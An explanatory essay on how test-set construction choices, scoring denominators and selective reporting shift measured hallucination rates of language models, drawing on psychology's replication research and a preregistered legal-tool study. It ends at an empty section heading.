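# Researcher degrees of freedom in hand-built hallucination test sets

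## What a hallucination rate is and which choices go into it

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by the source the model is working from. A hallucination rate is the share of a model's answers that count as hallucinated. To measure it, researchers give the model a test set, which is a collection of items that each contain a question or task and a reference answer or source document. A judge, either a person or another model, then labels each answer as correct, hallucinated or abstained. The "abstained" label covers refusals to answer and responses such as "I don't know."

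Many people write their own hallucination test sets because the public ones don't cover the subject or product they care about. They have to decide where the questions come from, how to phrase them, which ones to throw out and what to do with refusals. Most of these decisions have more than one defensible answer, and the choice can change the hallucination rate. Psychologists call such decisions researcher degrees of freedom, and have learned that flexible analysis can fill a literature with false positives (effects that are not really there).

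An early and very small test set shows how much these choices can affect a hallucination rate. In *HALO*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2023) proposed a formal vocabulary for classifying hallucinations. To get examples to try it on, they gathered 40 prompts from nine web sources, including Reddit posts and New York Times articles, and gave all 40 to Google's Bard, OpenAI's ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Anthropic's Claude. Bard hallucinated on 25 prompts (62.5%), ChatGPT on 17 (42.5%) and Claude on 16 (40%).

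A single prompt separates ChatGPT from Claude. It did not separate them for long, either. Nananukul and Kejriwal ran the prompts in October 2023 and again in March 2024, and in one of the two runs both chatbots hallucinated on exactly 16. (The paper's text and its table disagree about which run came first.)

The origin of the prompts matters more than the gap. Nananukul and Kejriwal describe the prompts as "known to induce hallucinatory responses". Each had already made one of the same three chatbots hallucinate, and someone had written about it online. So 62.5% is better read as the share of these notorious prompts on which Bard failed when someone tried them again, not as the share of falsehoods in what it told ordinary users. A chatbot whose failures supplied most of the prompts would also start at a disadvantage against the other two. Collecting prompts this way is reasonable for someone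 who wants examples of hallucination, and Nananukul and Kejriwal call their own comparison "cursory", but readers could mistake the percentages for results from a test of everyday use.

### The rate one wants to know

The 40 prompts lack a target quantity, meaning the rate a test is supposed to estimate. To state one, a researcher has to name a model, a population of users' questions and a definition of hallucination.

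The definition of a hallucination varies with the task and the type of error, and there is limited agreement on a standard one (*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, 2026). The choice of definition can reverse the verdict on a single answer. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, counts an answer as a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the input. It treats falsehood as a separate problem, called factuality. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held, and it answers "Tokyo". This is false, because Paris had hosted the Games since, but *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. If the model is instead given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars, and is asked where they took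 place according to the document, "Paris" is a hallucination even though it is true. A judge who only checked facts would count the first answer as a hallucination but not the second.

Hallucination and lack of knowledge need different remedies, because a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when it is unsure, but abstaining doesn't add to its knowledge. Separating the two is hard for outsiders, who rarely know what a model's training data contained. Bang and colleagues get around this by writing questions from Wikipedia and assuming that most advanced models have trained on it.

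Other definitions broaden the term in different ways. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), which tests models on open-ended research in databases, counts an insight as hallucinated when it is factually correct but the model could not have derived it from the data provided. Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 4.08% on this measure and Gemini 3 Flash 0.61%. Nananukul and Kejriwal include failures to follow instructions and calculations with correct steps but a wrong final answer, though they acknowledge a dispute over whether such logical errors are hallucinations.

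### Building a set of 100 questions

Suppose a hospital pharmacist plans to write 100 questions to measure how often a chatbot tells patients something false when they ask about their medicines.

The pharmacist needs a source frame, the collection of documents, topics or user questions from which to draw the items. Package leaflets would work and supply clean reference answers, but patients ask many things that no leaflet covers. A log of real questions from the pharmacy counter is closer to the target quantity, but the answers are much harder to mark. A file of complaints about the chatbot would yield many hallucinations but be of little use for estimating how common they are. Large developers face the same choice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives results for three frames: prompts typical of fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, conversations that users had flagged for factual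 errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the following month, relies on flagged conversations, a frame similar to the 40 prompts of 2023. In both documents OpenAI warns readers not to treat the rates as those of everyday use.

The next step is drafting the questions, and a drug leaflet holds dozens of facts to choose from. The maximum daily dose of paracetamol appears on many web pages, while the storage temperature of a rare eye drop may appear on three. Choosing obscure facts raises the hallucination rate. Including questions with no answer, such as one about a drug that doesn't exist, probably raises it too. Bang and colleagues devote one of their tests to such questions, where the only good response is to abstain.

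The wording of the questions is another choice. "What is the maximum daily dose?" and "What is the maximum daily dose? Say so if you are not sure" ask for the same fact, but the longer version invites the model to abstain. Smaller differences can matter too. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reports "severe multiplicity" in hallucination benchmarks, meaning that results on the same items shift with the form of the prompt.

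After drafting the questions, the pharmacist will sensibly do a trial run to catch broken ones. This involves more choices, such as which model to use, whether to allow it web search, how long to let it reason and whether to ask each question once or five times. The trial run also gives the pharmacist a first estimate of the hallucination rate, so they make every later decision knowing, at least roughly, whether it will raise or lower the rate.

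Suppose the trial produces 60 correct answers, 25 wrong ones and 15 abstentions, for a rate of 25%. If the pharmacist drops 20 questions that the model answered correctly, because they are too easy to distinguish good chatbots from bad ones, the rate rises to 25 in 80, or 31%. If instead the pharmacist rechecks the 25 wrong answers against the leaflets, finds that 8 of the questions were ambiguous or had outdated reference answers, and drops those, the rate falls to 17 in 92, or 18%. A conscientious person might do either. However, the recheck misses bad questions among the 60 "correct" answers, where the model and the reference share a mistake, because nobody rechecks answers that seem right.

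Scorers must decide how to label an answer that gets a drug's dose right but a side effect wrong. A yes-or-no label treats it the same as a wholly invented answer, a weakness that *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of the field, finds in many benchmarks. The alternative is to score each claim separately, which can give a very different rate. If 3% of a chatbot's claims are false, each answer contains ten claims and the errors are independent, then about 26% of its answers contain an error. OpenAI rightly reports both types of rate for GPT-5.6.

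The judge is a choice as well. A model is cheap and fast as a judge, but the *Large Language Models Hallucination* survey warns that such judges can fall for an answer that merely sounds credible, and that the order in which they see answers can sway them. Human labels are not beyond question either. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* had people review cases in which models disagreed with a benchmark's existing labels, and concluded that fixed labels are a limited basis for evaluation. (That procedure shares the pharmacist's trap: where the model and the label agree on something false, no review takes place.)

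Reporting is the last step, and the rate can still change there after all the questions are final. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, used archived copies to track changes to OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. On the afternoon of September 3, the post gave Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%. By 5:20 p.m. the figure was 2%, and by the next evening it was 4.2% again. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra hallucinated about a third as often as Sol by the original figures, and about a fifth as often by the temporary ones. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. That may well be true, but noise of that size is about as large as Astra's entire 4.2% rate.

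### Three denominators

The pharmacist's trial gave 60 correct answers, 25 wrong ones and 15 abstentions. Before anyone drops a question, those counts already support three different hallucination rates:

- 25 of all 100 answers, or 25%. This is how often a patient who asks something gets a falsehood back.
- 25 of the 85 attempted answers, or 29%. This is how often the chatbot is wrong when it commits itself.
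- 25 of the 40 answers that were not correct, or 62.5%. This is how often the chatbot, lacking the right answer, states something false instead of abstaining.

All three are legitimate, but a rate reported without its denominator is close to meaningless. (The match with Bard's 62.5% is a coincidence, since that figure is a share of all answers.) Nananukul and Kejriwal published the counts needed to calculate all three for the chatbots of 2023.

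| Chatbot | Correct | Hallucinated | Refused | Rate, all answers | Rate, attempted answers | Rate, answers not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 15 | 25 | 0 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 13 | 17 | 10 | 42.5% | 57% | 63% |
| Claude | 13 | 16 | 11 | 40% | 55% | 59% |

Bard's hallucination rate is 20 points higher than ChatGPT's as a share of all answers, 6 points higher as a share of attempted answers, and 37 points higher as a share of answers that were not correct. Bard also gave more correct answers than either rival. Unlike them, it never refused to answer, which Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest partly explains its results.

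Newer models show the same pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and calculates error rates over all answers, including abstentions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% and o4-mini on 75%, although they were right about equally often (22% and 24%). The error rates differ because gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and o4-mini on only 1%. Among attempted answers, the error rates would be 54% and 76%, which still clearly favors gpt-5-thinking-mini but by a much smaller margin. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a change in the other direction, in which the model abstained less than its predecessor and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers.

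### Sampling error and bias

Even if everyone agreed on every choice so far, the rate would still vary somewhat depending on which 100 questions the pharmacist drew from the frame. This chance variation is sampling error, and statisticians express it as an interval around the observed rate. If the pharmacist repeated the draw many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

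The textbook 95% confidence interval is the observed rate *p* plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of items. For 20 hallucinations in 100 answers, that gives 12% to 28%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using this formula on small test sets. They simulated 80,000 sets of 3 to 100 questions with known true rates and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the supposed 95% interval did so only 92.5% of the time.

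That shortfall is not dramatic. The formula does much worse near zero, which is where good models now tend to score. A model with no hallucinations in 100 answers gets an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the matter were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

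with *z* = 1.96 for 95%. For 20 in 100 it runs from about 13% to 29%, and for 0 in 100 from 0% to about 4%.

On the 40 prompts from 2023, the Wilson interval for the hallucination rate is 29% to 58% for ChatGPT and 26% to 55% for Claude. Since both chatbots answered the same prompts, they can be compared more directly, prompt by prompt. The paper counts nine prompts on which both hallucinated, which leaves eight on which only ChatGPT did and seven on which only Claude did, the most even split possible for 15 prompts.

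These intervals assume that the items are independent. If the pharmacist writes five questions from each of 20 leaflets, and the chatbot is much more accurate on some drugs than on others, the 100 answers hold less information than 100 independent ones would, and the interval should be wider. Bowyer and colleagues tested several methods on grouped questions like these and found that only a Bayesian model that accounted for the grouping achieved its stated coverage at every size. Computing an interval also requires *n*, which the Astra system card does not give for the hallucination test, as two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out to Forlini. With 500 items, a rate of 4.2% would have an interval of roughly 3% to 6%. With 5,000, the interval would be 3.7% to 4.8%.

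Adding items reduces sampling error, but halving it takes four times as many. It doesn't reduce bias, which is the gap between the target quantity and the rate the test would give if its author kept drawing items in the same way forever. If the test had 4,000 prompts instead of 40, all from published reports of hallucinations, and Claude's rate stayed at 40%, the interval would narrow to between 38.5% and 41.5%. That would be a precise estimate of how often Claude fails on prompts already known to cause failures, but it wouldn't show how often Claude misleads an ordinary user.

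A confidence interval for a hallucination rate does not account for researcher degrees of freedom. It is calculated as if the sampling frame, the question wording, the dropped items and the judge were fixed, so two careful teams that choose these differently can publish narrow intervals that do not overlap.

A biased test set can often still rank models reasonably well if the bias affects them all equally. OpenAI uses its flagged conversations this way. It disclaims the absolute rates but reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than Sol. However, those conversations came from users of earlier models. If Sol was one of those models, the set includes some of Sol's own recorded mistakes and none of Astra's. That could explain part of Astra's lead, and a larger set of the same kind would not show how much.

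## How psychology measured the effect of researchers' choices

In the early 2010s, many psychologists stopped believing much of what their journals published. Published experiments nearly always reported the expected effect, but other laboratories often found little or no effect when they repeated them. This became known as the replication crisis. To explain it, psychologists ran simulations and experiments on research itself, measuring how much researchers' ordinary, defensible choices can change a result.

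Most of this work concerns statistical significance. An experimenter compares two groups and calculates a *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment has no effect. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant. If a treatment does nothing and the researcher runs a single test planned in advance, the chance of a false positive is 5%.

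### Four flexible choices

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) calculated how a researcher's freedom to choose changes that 5%. They simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect, drawing 15,000 random samples for each scenario. The basic experiment had two groups of 20 people. They then tried a few alternatives and counted how often at least one gave a significant result.

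| What the researcher is free to do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing: one planned test | 5% |
| A. Use either of two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| B. Add 10 people per group if the first test is not significant | 7.7% |
| C. Take gender into account, or not | 11.7% |
| D. Run three conditions and compare any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
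| All four | 60.7% |

None of these choices looks like cheating, and none raises the chance of a false positive much on its own. Together they raise it to about the chance of getting at least one false positive in 18 independent tests of treatments that don't work.

The 61% applies to a researcher who uses all four freedoms and reports whatever succeeds. It doesn't estimate how many published findings are false. On the other hand, Simmons and colleagues left out several common freedoms, including excluding data, the one closest to dropping items from a test set. They checked about 30 articles to see how psychologists handled suspiciously fast or slow reaction times. Some researchers discarded anything under 100 milliseconds, others anything under 300. The cutoff for "too slow" ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Any of these rules is defensible, so a researcher can easily justify the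 one that happens to help.

They also ran a real experiment to show that the method could appear to prove something impossible. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track. After adjusting for their fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates (*p* = 0.040). This account was accurate, but it left out that the researchers had tested 34 students with three songs, checked the results after roughly every 10 participants, and collected about a dozen other measures. Without the adjustment for father's age, the difference was far from significant (*p* = 0.33).

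Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn later named this behavior p-hacking. They recall (2018) that many researchers, themselves included, readily admitted to dropping measures, conditions or participants to reach significance. These researchers had thought of it as a minor offense, like jaywalking, until the simulations made it look more like bank robbery.

### Forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the bias caused by "hacking", or trying one analysis after another until something works, can also arise when a researcher runs only one analysis and has no wish to mislead anyone.

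The result of a statistical test *T* depends on the data *y* and on φ, the choices that go into the test, such as which cases to exclude. A researcher who fixes the choices in advance reports *T*(*y*; φ). One who fishes for a result calculates the test under many different φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think that most researchers instead report *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), a single test whose details depend on the data. With other data, these researchers would have made other choices that seemed just as natural, but they see only one data set, so they don't feel that they are making choices.

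The pharmacist from the previous section did this when rechecking only the questions the chatbot got wrong. If the chatbot had failed on different questions, the pharmacist would have rechecked those and dropped different ones.

Psychologists do something similar when they edit questionnaires. Rubin (2017) describes a researcher who decides whether to drop a question based on how consistent the answers to the remaining questions are in the current sample. Another sample from the same population could lead to the opposite decision. Gelman and Loken found a real case in a study of men's arm circumference and their views on redistributing wealth. The key result was not significant among Americans when the researchers used the scale from their Danish study. Two of its questions concerned European-style market intervention, which might well have sounded odd to Americans. The result became significant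 when the researchers removed them.

Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to criticize researchers for what they would have done with data they never had, because a *p*-value depends on such data. It is the probability of a result at least this extreme if someone repeated the whole procedure in a world with no effect. If the procedure would have changed with the data, the calculation is wrong.

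Some researchers also insist that they planned everything beforehand. One team reported that women were three times more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility, and said it had set out to test that hypothesis. Gelman and Loken accept this, but point out that the hypothesis left much of the analysis open. The team compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. Another team, publishing on women's votes in the same journal in the same year, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and excluded the rest. Both found significant results. This shows that "standard practice" allowed both comparisons, though it doesn't prove that the data drove either team's choice.

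Gelman and Loken add that flexibility would matter much less if real differences and samples were large and measurements were precise. Likewise, in hallucination tests, a few questionable exclusions could not explain the gap between o4-mini's 75% error rate and gpt-5-thinking-mini's 26%, but they could easily affect a comparison between two models with error rates of 4% and 2%.

### One hundred replications

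In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals to find out how often published findings failed to replicate. The project's 270 contributors drew the studies from articles published in 2008, usually took the last experiment in each article, and obtained the original materials where they could. They sent their plans to the original researchers for comment, registered the plans publicly, and used samples large enough to have a good chance of detecting effects of the original size.

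The original studies had significant results 97% of the time, compared with 36% for the replications. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell by about half, from 0.403 to 0.197.

The 36% is one of several possible measures of success. The replication teams judged that 39% of the effects had replicated, and 47% of the original effect sizes fell within the replication's 95% confidence interval. Combining each original result with its replication left 68% significant, but this assumes the original results were unbiased, which is doubtful because journals' preference for significant results tends to bias published effects upward.

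The project could not measure how much of the decline came from p-hacking, from journals rejecting null results, or from differences between the original studies and the replications. The decline is still good evidence that the published record was too optimistic. Chance alone is a poor explanation for effects shrinking by half on average, though it can make an individual replication miss a real effect.

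Hallucination testers could also learn from how the researchers chose the studies. To limit cherry-picking, the researchers defined a source frame (the 2008 issues) and released articles to the teams in small batches, starting with the first issue of the year. Teams still often passed over some kinds of studies, such as those that needed macaques or brain scanners, but the researchers counted what dropped out. Of 488 articles, 158 became available, teams claimed 111 of these, and the teams finished 100 of the 113 replications they started. Reports of hallucination rates rarely include such an account of the questions left out of the test.

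Repeating a study with its original materials does not test the effect of one major choice, the choice of materials. If the materials produced the result, the replication will produce it again.

Studies that vary only the analysis have the same limit. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* reports on a project in which 38 individuals and groups analyzed the same recordings from fNIRS, a brain-imaging method that measures blood oxygen with light. At least 80% of the groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses about the participants as a whole. That is decent agreement, but everyone started from data that someone else had collected.

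### Fifteen teams, five hypotheses

The closest parallel in psychology to writing a hallucination test set is an experiment that varied the study materials. In *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests*, Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020) took five hypotheses, each supported by one unpublished study, and asked 15 research teams to design their own tests. The teams saw neither the original materials nor each other's, apart from a few teams that included the original researchers. To avoid revealing the expected answer, Landy and colleagues phrased each hypothesis as an open question. One question was whether negotiators who open with extreme offers earn more trust, less trust or the same amount.

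With the original materials included, this gave 64 sets, or 12 to 13 per hypothesis. Landy and colleagues then recruited about 7,500 people online and randomly assigned each person to one set per hypothesis. Because assignment was random, differences in the results beyond sampling error had to come from the materials. They later repeated the study with about 7,500 more people from a different survey company.

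The choice of materials could decide whether an effect was positive or negative. For four of the five hypotheses, at least one team's materials produced a significant effect in one direction and another team's produced one in the opposite direction. The same happened for three of the five in the repeat. The narrowest range of effects for any hypothesis was from *d* = −0.37 to +0.26, where *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

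| Question | Average effect, first round | Average effect, repeat | Variance due to chance, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people report having automatic prejudices? | *d* = 0.07 | *d* = −0.07 | 1% |
| Do extreme first offers reduce trust? | *d* = 1.04 | *d* = 0.61 | 2% |
| Do people morally praise needless work? | *d* = 0.33 | *d* = 0.24 | 6% |
| Does breaking a sports league's rules on doping seem worse than breaking the law? | *d* = 0.07 | *d* = 0.03 | 12% |
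| Are people who judge by moral rules happier? | *r* = 0.06 | *r* = 0.03 | 24% |

The last column gives the share of the variation between versions that sampling error can explain. For the question about prejudice, it is 1%, and the materials account for nearly all the rest. With a few dozen people per version instead of several hundred, sampling error would have explained a larger share, and the effect of the materials would have been harder to see.

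When Landy and colleagues used the original materials, all five original effects replicated in the data pooled over both rounds. Across all the designs, however, only the hypotheses about extreme offers and needless work were supported. An ordinary replication project would have reused the original materials and confirmed all five. The 64 effects from the first round also correlated at 0.92 with those from the repeat, although they tended to be smaller the second time. A set of materials can therefore give highly repeatable results that are weak evidence about the broader question.

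The prejudice study shows how this can happen. The original questionnaire asked people whether they "sometimes" had prejudiced feelings they could not prevent, even if they did not agree with them. Most people said yes. In hindsight, Landy and colleagues suspect that such qualifiers made people more likely to agree. When other teams wrote their own questions, the average effect was close to zero. This study also resembles a hallucination test more than the others do, because it estimates a level (how much prejudice people report). The effect of a quirk in wording often cancels out in a comparison, but it can't when a study estimates a level.

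The disagreement does not seem to come from a few careless teams. Landy and colleagues asked outside scientists to rate how informative each set was, and removing the 18 lowest-rated sets barely changed the conclusions. No team was consistently better than the others at producing large effects. The experiment probably understates how much designs vary, because the organizers recruited teams through their own networks and allowed only online questionnaires that took five minutes or less.

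Hallucination rates may not vary by the same amount, because moral judgments are less clear-cut than facts such as a drug's maximum dose. To find out, researchers could follow the experiment's design by having several people independently write test sets for the same target quantity, then giving all the sets to the same model.

### Questions are a sample too

An older statistical argument lies behind this. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticized studies of language that tested people on a small selection of words and then drew conclusions about words in general. The researchers accounted for having sampled people, but treated their chosen words as the full set. Judd, Westfall and Kenny extended the criticism in 2012 to social psychology, where experimenters often show many participants a handful of faces or stories. By adding participants, experimenters learn more about how people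 react to those faces or stories, but not about how they would react to different ones.

In a hallucination test there is usually one model in place of the many participants, and the questions are the sample. The intervals in the previous section already treat them this way. The mistake creeps in when someone asks every question many times and counts each answer as a new observation. Suppose a test has *k* questions and the model answers each one *m* times. The standard error of the hallucination rate, meaning its typical distance from the true rate because of chance, is

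$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/m}{k}}$$

Here σ<sub>b</sub>² is the variance between questions, since some are harder than others, and σ<sub>w</sub>² is the variance between repeated answers to the same question. Only the contribution from σ<sub>w</sub>² shrinks as *m* grows.

With 100 questions and a true rate of 20%, the standard error is 4 points if the model answers each question once. If it answers each one 50 times, a calculation that treats the 5,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.6 points. But if half the variance lies between questions, the standard error is actually 2.9 points. No number of repetitions could bring it below 2.8, so the pharmacist would have to write more questions to reduce it further.

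### The highest of eight test sets

The psychologists' results concern significance and effect sizes, but the arithmetic of selection carries over to rates. Suppose that a chatbot's true hallucination rate is again 20%, and that someone draws eight separate sets of 100 questions from the same frame. Each set gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 4 points. On average, the highest of eight independent draws from a normal distribution lies 1.42 standard errors above the mean. The expected highest rate is therefore

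$$20 + 1.42 \times 4 \approx 25.7\%$$

and the expected lowest is about 14.3%. Nobody has written a bad question or mislabeled an answer. The whole shift comes from reporting one set because of its result.

The eight versions of a real test set usually overlap. If they share 50 questions and each has 50 of its own, their rates correlate at 0.5, provided the model answers the shared questions the same way every time. The shared questions raise or lower all eight rates together, so only the unshared questions create differences to select from. This multiplies the shift from selection by √(1 − 0.5), reducing it to about 4 points, so the highest version averages 24% and the lowest 16%.

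A 95% interval would not necessarily reveal selective reporting. With 26 hallucinations in 100 answers, the Wilson interval runs from 18% to 35%, which still includes the true rate of 20%. Selective reporting can distort comparisons even more. Two developers might have models that both hallucinate 20% of the time. If one developer publishes its lowest result, 14 in 100, and a critic publishes the other model's highest, 26 in 100, the difference would be significant on a standard test (*p* ≈ 0.03), although the true rates are equal.

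This can also happen without anyone hiding results, if eight groups each build one test set in good faith and journalists write about the most alarming result.

So far the versions differ only by chance. Landy and colleagues' results suggest that sets by different authors would also differ systematically, since one author likes obscure facts and another likes common ones. Suppose these preferences typically shift a set's true rate by 5 points either way (an assumed figure). The total spread is then √(4² + 5²), or 6.4 points, and the highest rate among eight independent sets averages about 29%. Giving each set 10,000 questions would nearly eliminate sampling error, but the highest rate would still average about 27%.

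### Preregistration's record

Simmons and colleagues first proposed disclosure as a remedy. In 2011 they asked authors to list all their measures and conditions, explain how they had decided on a sample size, and report the result with any dropped observations included. The last rule would suit a test set well. Under it, the pharmacist who dropped 8 ambiguous questions would report 18% without them and 25% with them.

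Voluntary disclosure was patchy. Simmons and colleagues checked three psychology journals and found 23 empirical articles that cited their recommendations on disclosure, but only 4 cited them for full disclosure. The most popular recommendation was a minimum of 20 participants per group, which the team considered the least important.

By then Simmons and colleagues had come to favor preregistration, in which researchers file a public, time-stamped plan before they can see any results. Their website, AsPredicted, asks eight questions, including how many observations the researcher will collect and exactly which ones they will exclude. They argue that only such a plan can settle whether the researcher chose the key analysis in advance. The plan also lets researchers make unusual exclusions without arousing suspicion.

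The best-known evidence that registration changes results comes from registered reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing the study however it turns out. In 2021, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of registration, because the format also includes the journal's promise to publish null results, and researchers may choose it for riskier hypotheses or for replications of findings they already doubt. Landy and colleagues, who preregistered their own analyses, noted in 2020 that nobody had yet shown a causal effect of preregistration on bias.

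Researchers also often deviate from their preregistered plans. In 2021, Claesen and colleagues examined 27 preregistered studies from the journal *Psychological Science* and found only two that had followed their plans without deviation. One study disclosed all its deviations, and nine disclosed none. Many of the deviations concerned sample sizes and exclusions. A deviation can be sensible. For example, Landy and colleagues collected new data after finding that a coding error had hidden half of one team's experiment, and they disclosed this in their paper.

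In 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported that new findings replicated at a high rate when laboratories used large samples, preregistration and open methods. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024, partly because the team had not preregistered the analyses behind the main claim, although the paper said they had. The retraction removed what had looked like strong evidence for preregistration, though it does not show that preregistration fails. It also shows that readers have to compare a paper with its preregistered plan.

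Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020 that preregistration does not improve a weak theory or a test that fits the theory badly, and that a researcher with a good theory needs it less. Its defenders can accept most of this. Simmons and colleagues say that preregistration is meant to let readers tell planned analyses from exploratory ones, and that it leaves researchers free to explore.

The critics have a point about test sets. Landy and colleagues preregistered their materials and still got significant effects in opposite directions. Registration stops a researcher from picking the highest-scoring of eight sets after seeing the scores, but not from writing an unusually hard set in the first place. A researcher can also tell whether a set will produce high or low scores before seeing any. When Landy and colleagues showed the materials to 141 scientists, their average forecasts correlated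 at 0.71 with the actual effects, and they did better than chance even at predicting which designs for the same hypothesis would give larger effects. Someone who knows chatbots well could probably do the same with a list of questions.

One team in hallucination research preregistered a hand-written test of legal research tools. Preregistration needs some adapting for this field, because anyone can privately try their questions on a public chatbot before filing the plan.

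### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of the psychology experiments tested whether an effect existed. A hallucination study usually estimates a rate and tests no hypothesis, so it has no 5% threshold to cross and no obvious "false positive". The 61% figure from the simulations therefore has no direct counterpart. A choice's effect is better measured in points added to or subtracted from the rate, which is why the best-of-eight example is in points.

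The direction of the bias is also less predictable in machine learning than in psychology, where researchers mostly wanted significant results. A developer wants a low hallucination rate for its own model and may not mind a high one for a competitor's. It can tune the prompts for its own model more carefully, or report the subset of questions on which that model does best. A researcher who builds a new test set has some reason to want high rates, because a test that every model passes attracts little interest. Readers can't correct for the bias without knowing who built the test and what they hoped to find.

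Test questions and answers that are online may also end up in a model's training data, which can lower its hallucination rate on those questions without any improvement elsewhere. Psychologists sometimes get participants who know the experiment, but they can usually recruit others. Someone testing a particular model can't replace it, so the remedy is to write new questions or keep the old ones private.

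The biggest difference between psychology experiments and hallucination tests is how much work it takes to try another version. Landy and colleagues needed about 15,000 people to compare 64 sets of materials. A hallucination tester can run eight versions of a test on a chatbot in an afternoon and, if a model judges the answers, score them the same day. Testers can therefore realistically publish the hallucination rate under every defensible combination of choices, which psychologists call a multiverse analysis. They can also easily try many versions and report only one. If the true rate is 20% and a tester tries 20 independent sets of 100 questions, the highest measured rate would average about 27.5%. With 100 sets, it would average about 30%.

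## Legal research tools: a hand-written test set registered in advance

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered test of legal research tools, shows fairly precisely what registration can do, because it reports enough counts for readers to redo the arithmetic. It tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which have long dominated legal research in the United States. The products use retrieval-augmented generation, meaning they search a legal database and give the documents they find to a language model, which writes the answer. Both companies had advertised this technique as a remedy for hallucination. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said the technique reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

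### The 202 queries

Magesh and colleagues assembled 202 open-ended queries in four groups:

- 80 general research questions, such as bar exam problems or "What are the four fair use factors?"
- 70 questions whose answers depend on the jurisdiction or the date, for example because federal appeals courts disagree or the law has just changed.
- 22 questions with a false premise. Two ask about the career of a judge who never existed.
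- 30 factual recall questions, such as who wrote an opinion or what year a court decided a case.

They took 40 queries verbatim, 20 from a bar exam preparation book and 20 from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks for language models. They wrote or adapted the other 162. Ten of the general questions repeat ten others with an irrelevant passage added in front, so the set provides slightly less information than 202 independent questions would.

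On March 22, 2024, the researchers registered the study and its queries on the Open Science Framework, a public registry. They said they did this to avoid "choosing queries based on hallucination results". Over the following month they ran the queries on LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI and, for comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4 without a database. They ran the same queries on a second Thomson Reuters product, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from May 23 to 27.

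A response counts as hallucinated if it contains any false statement or cites a source that doesn't support its claims. It counts as incomplete if the tool refuses, gives irrelevant information or states the law correctly without citing anything. Only a correct answer with valid citations counts as accurate.

Three people labeled the responses by hand. A fourth, who had only the written criteria, relabeled a random sample of 48 and agreed with the original labels on 85.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77. This is good for material as hard to classify as case law, and it shows that different people can apply these criteria consistently. Other reasonable criteria might still give a different hallucination rate.

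The table gives each tool's results, calculated from the published counts, with 95% Wilson intervals in parentheses.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% (58–71) | 18% (14–24) | 17% (12–23) | 21% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% (15–26) | 63% (57–70) | 17% (12–23) | 46% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% (35–49) | 25% (20–32) | 33% (27–39) | 44% |
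| GPT-4 | 49% (42–55) | 8% (5–13) | 43% (36–50) | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Practical Law each hallucinated on 34 queries, but Practical Law gave a complete answer to only 74, so its complete answers were more than twice as likely to be hallucinated. The order reverses with the third denominator from the pharmacist's example, the answers that were not accurate. Hallucinations made up 21% of these for Practical Law and 48% for Lexis+ AI.

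### What registration prevented

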